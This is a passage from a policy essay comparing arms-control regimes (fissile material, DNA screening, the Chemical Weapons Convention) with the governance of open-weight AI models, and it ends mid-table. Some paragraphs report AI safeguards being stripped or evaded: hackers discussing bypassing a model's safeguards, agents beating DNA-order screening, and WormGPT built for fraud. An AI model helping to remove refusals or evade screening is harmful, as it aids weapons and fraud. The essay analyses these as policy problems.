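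Outside pressure has not restored access either. UN resolutions against Iran came back into force on 28 September 2025 at the request of France, Germany and Britain (Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025)). The IAEA's board twice postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, with 23 votes in favour (bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)). The Council is divided, and Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda of a recent meeting. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in stages.

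### Why control of the material was possible

Control of plutonium and highly enriched uranium depended on physical facts that no treaty could have created. Nobody knows how to make a nuclear weapon without one of these materials or something equally hard to produce, so a state with a perfect design but no material cannot build a bomb. Production requires special plants and equipment from a fairly small number of suppliers. It also leaves traces, such as the particles in North Korea's samples, that can reveal a false declaration years later.

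Civilian uses of nuclear material were also easier to separate from military ones than those of most dual-use technologies. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, and many research reactors have switched to low-enriched fuel. Governments could therefore restrict the most dangerous material without giving up nuclear power. Plutonium from reprocessing is the main exception, because some countries use it as reactor fuel.

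A chokepoint is an input that is needed, scarce and detectable enough that controlling it limits the whole activity. Several AI proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as one. But a chokepoint can weaken over time. Centrifuges made uranium enrichment much easier to hide, because they need smaller buildings and less electricity than the plants the United States used during the Cold War. Uranium ore is also fairly common, so control depends on watching the few steps that turn it into weapons material.

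Control is easiest to maintain when a government can remove the material altogether. In 1994, with the Kazakh government's agreement, the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan, so it could no longer be stolen from there.

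## Scarce inputs that open-weight models still depend on

Nobody can remove a released model as the United States removed Kazakhstan's uranium, but anyone who wants to do harm with one still needs a computer that can run it, which they may own or rent. To make a biological or chemical weapon, they also need physical materials, which a model cannot supply. If these inputs are hard enough to get, controlling them could limit the harm even after a release.

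### Chips for training and chips for running

Developers need specialised chips to train a model and users need them to run it, but in very different quantities. Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for a common type. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A training run of that size would take:

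10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds of chip time, or about 7 million chip-hours

That is roughly 10,000 chips working for a month.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and the main limit is usually memory, because the chips need quick access to all the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in a format that uses 4 bits, or half a byte, for each. The weights therefore take up:

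2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Many AI chips have 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them to hold K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights, and more to hold the text that the model is working on. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 104 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the calculation required but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

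Newer chips have more memory. Dell's copy of the K3 page lists one compatible type of server, whose eight Nvidia B300 chips have more than 2 terabytes of memory in total. Few individuals could afford such a server, but many companies could, as could a well-funded criminal group.

Some hobbyists use cheaper machines and accept slower answers. The blog Alpha Insights relays one user's claim from January 2026 that he ran Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on two Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. He reported 24 tokens per second, faster than most people read. If the claim is right, K3's weights would just fit on three such computers.

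Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta with 30 billion parameters, scored about the same as Kimi K2.5, which is 33 times larger and was released in January. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which is even smaller, scored slightly higher than both. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a page on Hugging Face, offers a compressed 17-gigabyte copy of Meta's model that fits on one high-end gaming graphics card and runs without a network connection.

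This fits Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that models able to run on a gaming card costing less than $2,500 trail the best systems by 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI warned that developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the delay in practical use may be longer. If the estimate still holds, a model as capable as K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, would run on a single gaming card in the first half of 2027 or soon after. This extrapolates from a handful of models, but it suggests that memory requirements keep the strongest open models off home computers for a year, give or take a few months.

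People can also rent the computing power to run these models. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with comparable older closed models.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

Advanced chips have several of the features that made fissile material controllable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three. Large training runs are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can exclude buyers through export licences. Officials can roughly estimate what a model may be able to do by counting the operations in its training run. The supply chain is also narrow, since the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from one Dutch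 company, ASML.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In September 2026, Epoch AI judged that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would improve its products substantially by 2030, but that export controls were holding back its most important ways of expanding. Chips also age, so a country that can't replace them falls behind, whereas highly enriched uranium stays usable for a very long time.

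Hatz describes researchers' proposal for an international system called Chips for Peace, modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly deny key inputs to countries that stay out. She also reports the objection that this could deepen the divide between technologically advanced states and everyone else. Many governments have long made the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

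The comparison no longer holds once a developer releases the weights. Each additional bomb needs more plutonium or uranium, but copying K3 takes only disk space. Existing copies would still work even if every chip that Moonshot used for training were destroyed. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, whereas a bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material however skilled its designers are.

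It is also harder to tell what a chip is for than what uranium is for. A power station can run on uranium that is no use in a bomb, but the same chips can train a language model or forecast the weather. Ansari points out that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Chips also don't leave anything like the particles that exposed North Korea's false declaration.

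Engineers could build a meter into each chip to count its operations and stop it at a licensed limit. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari argues that a meter need not be tamper-proof if it reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and sufficiently wide deployment another four years. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips. Chips already in use would have no meter, and people could go on using them to run open models.

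Chip controls can therefore affect which open models appear next, and when, but not the use of existing ones. Their effect on new models is also limited. Moonshot launched K3 after almost four years of American restrictions, and nobody has shown how much chips contributed to Chinese models falling further behind afterwards.

### What a hosting company can see

Because few people own enough hardware to run the largest open models, many use them through a company that runs the model on its own servers. That company can log requests, filter them and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A repository such as Hugging Face can act only before a download, by taking down the model's page or asking people to identify themselves.

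Cloud companies that rent out bare chips see less. They usually don't inspect what a customer is computing, but their billing systems record which chips the customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Ansari reports that software trained on this kind of data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The test did not include customers trying to disguise their work.

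Most of these methods are designed to detect large training runs, so they would miss most uses of a released model. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two chips), compared with 7 million in the example above. Running K3 on 18 chips for a month would take about 13,000 chip-hours, which is routine for a cloud company. A threshold low enough to detect either would also flag a huge number of innocent customers.

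Identity checks are more promising because they don't depend on the size of the job. A cloud company that knows its customers can refuse a sanctioned group and can tell the police who rented the machines. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A customer can also split the work among several companies or go to a country with no such rule. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips addresses part of this problem, though it mainly governs who gets the computing power.

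Hosting checks don't reach a private copy on the user's own machine. People with something to hide have the strongest reason to avoid hosts, and they may not wait for the checks to tighten. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Hosting checks will probably catch careless or casual users and, for a year or so, some more serious ones who can't afford the hardware for the biggest models.

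### Screening orders for DNA and chemicals

A person who wants to make a pathogen from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies screen orders. Software compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason before filling or refusing the order. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a closed model or an open one, so releasing a model's weights doesn't remove this safeguard.

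Screening began as a voluntary practice, and governments have been slow to require it. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. The rule applied only to those buyers, so someone with private money could still use a supplier that didn't screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

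The most obvious gap is a supplier that doesn't screen. Even careful suppliers usually can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere, and some laboratories now own machines that make short pieces of DNA. Screening also doesn't cover samples that a laboratory already has. AI adds to these problems, as Wittmann and colleagues showed with their redesigned proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading screening. Screening companies will have to keep updating their software as models improve.

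Chemical precursors, the ingredients of weapons and explosives, are harder to screen than synthetic DNA. A seller can tell a good deal about the possible use of DNA from its sequence, but a common industrial chemical is the same whoever orders it, so its seller has to judge the customer and the quantity instead. Since 2021 the EU has barred members of the public from buying certain explosives precursors without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Treaty declarations about chemical weapons mainly cover factories and trade, so controlling small purchases depends on rules like these.

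### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Access to materials matters less if attackers lack the skill to use them, but AI might supply that skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

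The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with nobody to teach them. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance, which was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

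The trial can't rule out that AI helped. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. There were also some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the team pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

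The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that much laboratory skill is tacit and easier to learn by watching someone. However, the team was surprised by how many beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher.

The trial left out other obstacles that a real attacker would face. The team supplied the laboratory, the DNA and the other materials, so nobody had to get past order screening. Participants also did each task separately, without carrying results from one to the next. But models have improved since, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. With a lag of around half a year, models about as good as those in the trial have probably been free to download since early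 2026. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much open models from early 2026 could help a beginner, but a poor guide to what Kimi K3 or its successors could do.

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from tasks done on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than those with only the internet. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection ran a small trial to see whether Beam helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. Assessors checked the plans against a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with one significant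 outlier. Reflection's laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

Automation could help beginners more than better advice would. The same biosecurity review describes AI systems that plan experiments and carry them out with laboratory equipment. If such equipment became common, a beginner could avoid much of the work that most of Hong's participants failed at. Screening materials would then matter more, and companies that run experiments to order would also need to check their customers.

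### Hardening targets against hacking

Hacking has no equivalent of a DNA order, since an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, which no government could ration. Defenders can instead make attacks less likely to succeed, mainly by finding and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. This helps whichever model an attacker uses and wherever they got it, so defenders don't need to know who has a copy.

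AI has made part of this work much faster. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. A well-staffed team can now work this quickly, but these figures don't show how many flaws remain, and not every bug would have been useful to an attacker.

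Mozilla had this help before anything comparable was free to download. Other defenders could get a similar head start if developers gave them early access to closed models. Some governments are also testing closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models.

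A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Working out an attack from a fix used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. The open model GLM-5.3 later did much the same. Finding flaws faster is therefore of limited use unless people also install the fixes faster.

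Browsers mostly update themselves, but a hospital may have to test an update on its equipment or wait for a supplier to approve it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic whom The Next Web also quotes calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's argument seems right for software that one company can update everywhere at once. A small hospital would probably benefit more from staff and money to install existing fixes than from another tool for finding flaws.

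## Banning a purpose instead of a substance

Some dangerous materials are too useful for governments to ration tightly. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and goes into plastics and medicines, but it was the first gas an army used as a weapon on a large scale, at Ypres in April 1915. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons deal with such materials by banning a purpose. They allow a waterworks to keep chlorine for cleaning water but forbid anyone to keep it for poisoning people. Diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

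### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

Governments considered controlling particular gases soon after the First World War. At the Washington Naval Conference, experts reported in January 1922 that it was impossible to restrict the manufacture of any one gas, because industry increasingly used several of them. They also saw no way to stop research that might discover new gases. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, some delegates thought laws might limit quantities, but most considered even that impractical. The experts suggested only a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians, which would still have allowed armies to use it against each other.

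The American delegation overruled its own experts, and the conference agreed to ban the use of gas in war. The resulting treaty failed, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 contained a similar ban. Neither stopped states from making and storing gas. Technical committees of the League of Nations worked on that problem for several years, and a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s contained the first full version of the general-purpose criterion. The draft never became law, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 later used the same idea.

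*Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex* gives two main reasons why the negotiators of the chemical treaty copied the biological one. First, many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so states could ban only some applications of them. Second, new discoveries could make a list of banned chemicals out of date. The treaty has three lists, called schedules, but they determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors check, not what counts as a weapon. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was on none of these lists at the time, but using it as a weapon was already illegal.

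### The rule clause by clause

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease or protecting people against biological weapons. The ban applies whatever the agent's origin, so it covers agents built from synthetic DNA.

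Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more detailed. The text, which the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty) publishes in full, begins with a very broad class. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon, as does every ingredient used to make one, unless the holder intends it for one of four kinds of purpose:

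- industrial, agricultural, research, medical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The treaty permits four categories of purpose and prohibits all others, without defining a "chemical weapons purpose". Its drafters therefore did not have to anticipate every way of misusing a chemical, and anyone who holds one must have a permitted purpose.

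Intent alone would be a weak test, because a government can claim any intention it likes. So the types and quantities must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. Suppose a town treats 20,000 cubic metres of water a day with 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre. It needs:

20,000 × 2 g = 40 kg a day, or about 14.6 tonnes a year

Quantity is better evidence of a large weapons programme than of one improvised attack. If the waterworks bought 100 tonnes a year, officials would have good reason to ask where the rest was going, even without knowing anyone's intentions. But a single missing cylinder would hardly show in the town's annual total.

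The quantity of a chemical can be evidence of its purpose. A few grams of nerve agent may be enough to test a gas mask, but no peaceful industry needs tonnes of it. The treaty applies similar reasoning to factories. A plant built since 1946 to make an unlisted chemical can count as a weapons factory if the chemical is usable in weapons and the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of it a year. Quantity is weaker evidence for germs, and type can matter more, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample.

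Article II also covers munitions and other equipment "specifically designed" for chemical attack. The design of these objects can be evidence of their purpose. Each part counts as a weapon on its own, so a state can't make its arsenal legal by storing the shells and the chemicals separately.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of chemical weapons. This did not remove chlorine from the country, which still needed it for ordinary purposes, and chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules. An OPCW fact-finding mission later concluded with high confidence that chlorine had been used there repeatedly and systematically as a weapon.

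On 6 March 2015 the UN Security Council condemned the use of "any toxic chemical, such as chlorine" as a weapon in Syria, and noted that such use by Syria would violate the convention. The United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2209 (2015), Security Council Condemns Use of Chlorine Gas* (2015) records that fourteen members voted in favour and Venezuela abstained. No state had to propose adding chlorine to a list. The members disagreed about who was responsible and how to respond. Russia voted for the text but insisted that only the OPCW's governing bodies could find a violation, and it rejected imposing sanctions without first trying to confirm the use. The fact-finding mission had no authority to identify the attacker.

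A later case shows how much work that can take. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 people whom investigators could name and affected dozens more. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. Laboratories examined the corrosion inside the cylinder and the chemistry of its paint, partly to check whether someone had staged the scene. Experts then simulated the impact to work out the helicopter's altitude and speed.

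The flight records that Syria's new government handed over did not show the helicopter. Investigators identified its base by ruling out other airfields, using satellite images and statements from people who had watched for aircraft. They think the old government may have left the mission out of its records. Their conclusion is convincing because many kinds of evidence support it, but the team is not a court, and it reached the conclusion more than nine years after the attack.

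In a small correction to the report in March 2026, the OPCW (2026) noted that industrial gas cylinders have many uses, so the markings described in the report were not meant to show where this one came from or what it had contained. The metal frame around the cylinder was better evidence of purpose, because someone had built it to help control the cylinder's fall, which a waterworks would not need to do.

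### From states to individuals

A treaty binds governments, so a ban on a purpose reaches private people only through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to criminalize the activities it prohibits. Some copy the convention's definition, as Kiribati did in its 2006 law. But in March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that only 131 of the 193 member states had laws covering all the basic requirements. Another 36 had partial laws, and 26 had passed none or had not reported any.

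The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes a similar duty on every state, including those outside the treaties. Governments must prohibit private groups and individuals from making, acquiring, possessing or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They must also punish anyone who attempts, assists or finances these acts. Police and prosecutors can therefore act on a plot before anyone releases a gas.

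National laws can also reach too far, as in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months, Bond put irritant chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and front door at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

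The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. The other three thought the statute plainly covered Bond, but that Congress had no power to go so far. Those three have a point about the literal text, since the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. A definition broad enough to cover every future weapon also covers much petty crime, which the majority had to rely on common sense to exclude.

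### Tear gas and drugs that act on the brain

The permitted purposes also cause disputes. Riot-control agents such as tear gas irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that soon disappear. The convention allows police to use them but bans them as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under attack can't easily tell tear gas from a deadlier chemical and may respond with one.

It isn't always clear which rule applies. Perry Robinson cites reports that the Turkish army used tear gas munitions against Kurdish fighters in south-eastern Turkey in May 1999, and that 20 of the fighters died. A government can call such an operation law enforcement because it is on its own territory, while others may reasonably call it war. The United States has long held that its forces may use riot-control agents in some defensive situations, such as when an enemy uses civilians as a shield.

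Chemicals that act on the central nervous system are a harder case. Some are ordinary anaesthetics, but a dose that makes one person sleep can kill another. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of such drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol. Russia could describe the operation as law enforcement. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the convention doesn't name these chemicals, but the criterion covers any that meet the convention's definition of a toxic chemical.

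In December 2021 the convention's member states voted, over Russia's opposition, that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision settled one of the main ambiguities without amending the treaty. It did not cover other ways of delivering the drugs, and a state that voted against it may continue to dispute it. Still, the purpose criterion let members interpret the treaty as technology changed, without having to agree on a list of drugs that hospitals also need.

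### What a rule about purpose can do before an attack

Critics of the rule can fairly object that purpose often can't be proved until after the harm is done. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard a month earlier, so the inspectors lost a chance to find out what the cylinders had been for.

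The rule also depends on officials who may not be checking for violations. In 2000, Perry Robinson noted that OPCW inspectors dealt only with the 29 chemicals and 14 chemical families then on the schedules. National authorities were responsible for everything else. He praised Britain's efforts as unmatched elsewhere, but pointed out that its annual report for 1998 did not mention the criterion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which treats the convention as a model for AI, claims that it works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. That seems too generous for unlisted chemicals, because the criterion made chlorine attacks illegal but gave inspectors no routine way to detect them in advance.

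Banning a purpose can be useful even if the ban itself detects nothing, because the rule doesn't go out of date and gives other measures a legal basis. Governments can stop an export of an unlisted chemical, prosecute a plot or investigate an attack without first proving that the substance belongs on a schedule. The OPCW has also been drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines to help chemical sellers notice suspicious buyers. A buyer's purpose can become apparent early if they lie about who they are or order a chemical their business would never use.

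### Applying the rule to open weights

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, points out that under the general-purpose criterion, the existing bans already apply to someone who uses AI to make a chemical or biological weapon. If a person asks a downloaded model for help in making a nerve agent and then makes it, the law doesn't need a special rule about the model. It is harder to say whether a ban on purpose could justify action against the model's weights before anyone uses them this way.

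A ban based on purpose does little to restrain the original developer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 for programming, research and almost any other use, so its purpose was about as general as a chlorine manufacturer's. Both companies can foresee that somebody may misuse their product, but that is different from intending the misuse. A government could make careless release illegal, but that rule would address negligence rather than purpose. A chlorine manufacturer can also stop supplying a suspicious customer, while Moonshot can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

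A user's purpose is more specific, but a file on a disk reveals little about it. Two people may download the same model, one to analyse medical records and the other to plan an attack. The only visible difference is in what they ask the model to do, and nobody else can see that if they run it at home.

Quantity is even less informative. A thousand tonnes of a toxic chemical needs more explanation than a gram, but a thousand copies of K3 can do no more than one unless the owner has enough computers to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption rather than centrifuges, and recommends moving controls to hardware. Computing power can be measured, but heavy use is also very weak evidence of purpose, because somebody who runs K3 around the clock may just have many customers.

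An AI law would also have to reverse the treaty's default, under which a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose. The law would have to presume that a model is legal unless someone has adapted, supplied or used it for a prohibited end. Millions of people have downloaded models for ordinary reasons, and it would be unreasonable to treat each copy as a weapon until its owner explained it.

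### Models adapted for a crime

The treaty's rule on "specifically designed" equipment transfers best. A derivative model can provide evidence of its maker's purpose that the original doesn't, because the maker chose the extra training data, decided which tests it should pass and perhaps advertised it to a particular group. In 2023, for example, a seller on criminal forums offered WormGPT, a chatbot reportedly built from an open model called GPT-J, as a tool for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software, which would make its purpose clear to prosecutors.

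Laws on other crimes already use this approach. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 requires states to outlaw making or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, when the maker or distributor intends them to be used that way. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence would cover only tools made or adapted for that purpose, not image generators in general.

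A similar offence could cover models fine-tuned to help make biological or chemical weapons. Some conduct involving such models is probably illegal already, since countries that follow Resolution 1540 punish people who assist a weapons plot. A separate offence would matter most when the maker publishes the model without knowing who will use it, because there may be no identifiable plot to assist. It would also give repositories a clear reason to remove the model.

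Any such law would need an exception for protective work. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on hazard-related biology to test whether the safeguards would hold. A person trying to build a dangerous assistant might do much the same with more harmful data. The Budapest Convention exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems, and the chemical treaty permits protective research. For a model, evidence of an honest purpose could include a written test plan, secure storage and a decision not to publish the weights.

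A purpose-based offence is hardest to apply to a model whose maker has only removed its refusals. Removing them makes the model more useful to criminals, but also to defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who had requests blocked by hosted models in July 2026. If the maker didn't train or advertise the model for a particular crime, a prosecutor would struggle to prove a prohibited purpose. Makers of specialised criminal models would therefore be easier to prosecute than makers of general models with their safeguards removed, even if the general models were more capable.

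## Chemical lists, declarations and factory inspections

A chemical factory, much like an AI model whose maker has removed its refusals, can serve many purposes, and an outsider can't tell from looking at it what the owner intends. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical held without a permitted purpose, but inspectors need something they can count, so governments report which factories make certain chemicals and roughly how much. The OPCW then sends inspectors to some of the larger factories.

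### Three schedules and a fourth class

The convention's three schedules rank chemicals by how useful they are in weapons and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, and their close relatives, if they have little or no peaceful use. Sarin and mustard gas are examples. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large quantities. For example, manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or can help someone make them, but that industry may produce in bulk. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

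| Class | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above | Limits on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g a year at most laboratories, any amount at a state's main facility | Every declared facility | Only to member states, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | Only between member states |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | Non-members must certify the end use |
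| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year | No special limit |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time. The sending and receiving governments must both notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. For a few Schedule 2 chemicals that are more toxic than thiodiglycol, the limits in the table fall to 100 kg and 1 tonne. For BZ, an incapacitating drug, they are 1 kg and 10 kg.

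Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals is freer. *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, reproduced on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a member to sell to a country outside the treaty if that country certifies the quantity, the use and the final user, and promises not to resell. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the treaty. Factories report only the Schedule 3 chemicals they make, so a company that buys 1,000 tonnes of phosgene and uses it up has no Schedule 3 site to declare, though its government still reports the national total of imports.

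The fourth class, which has no list, covers "discrete organic chemicals". NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, defines these as all carbon compounds except a few simple types such as carbon's oxides. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. NACWC explains that governments declare the other plants because someone could easily misuse them to make chemical weapons. The 30-tonne limit is lower because nerve agents contain phosphorus, and many also contain fluorine or sulphur, so a plant that already handles these elements is closer to being able to make a nerve agent.

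Governments collect the figures from the people who handle the chemicals. In Britain, according to the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the duty to provide information covers companies, universities and individuals, and officials deal with about 350 organisations a year. Making, keeping or using certain very toxic chemicals also requires a licence.

### A phosgene plant and a plant off the lists

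Suppose a plant makes 40 tonnes of phosgene a year and no other declarable chemicals. Its output is above the 30-tonne threshold, so its government must declare the site's name, owner, location and main activities, and the purpose of the phosgene. The government reports the amount only as a range of 30 to 200 tonnes, so the OPCW doesn't learn whether the plant made 40 tonnes or 190. Inspectors don't make routine visits because the site's output is below the 200-tonne threshold for inspection. If a second plant on the same site made 170 tonnes, the total would be 210 tonnes and the site could be inspected.

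The 200-tonne inspection threshold limits how many factories the OPCW has to visit and how many companies have to receive inspectors. It can't mark the point where a chemical becomes dangerous, because forty tonnes of phosgene would be a substantial stock for an army.

A second plant makes 250 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical that contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. For this plant, the thresholds for declaration and inspection are both 200 tonnes, so its government declares the site and inspectors can visit. Under *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*, the declaration gives the site's main activities and a production range, here "under 1,000 tonnes", but it need not name the chemical. The inspectors mainly want to know what else the equipment could make. If the plant cut its output to 40 tonnes, its government would not have to declare it. If the chemical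 contained phosphorus, the government would have to declare the plant even at 40 tonnes, but inspectors still wouldn't visit.

### How inspectors choose a site and what they see

The OPCW uses a weighted lottery to choose which Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals to inspect. The weights spread inspections around the world and take account of what each site makes and how. No site receives more than two of these inspections a year. Across both classes, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus one for every 20 sites it declares, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites therefore receives at most 8. Countries reach the maximum at 340 sites, so inspectors would visit no more than 2% of the sites in a country with 1,000. Inspectors visit Schedule 2 sites more often, at a frequency the OPCW sets by assessing each site's risk.

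In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declared sites in 80 countries, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. Its inspectors made 200 visits that year.

| Class | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
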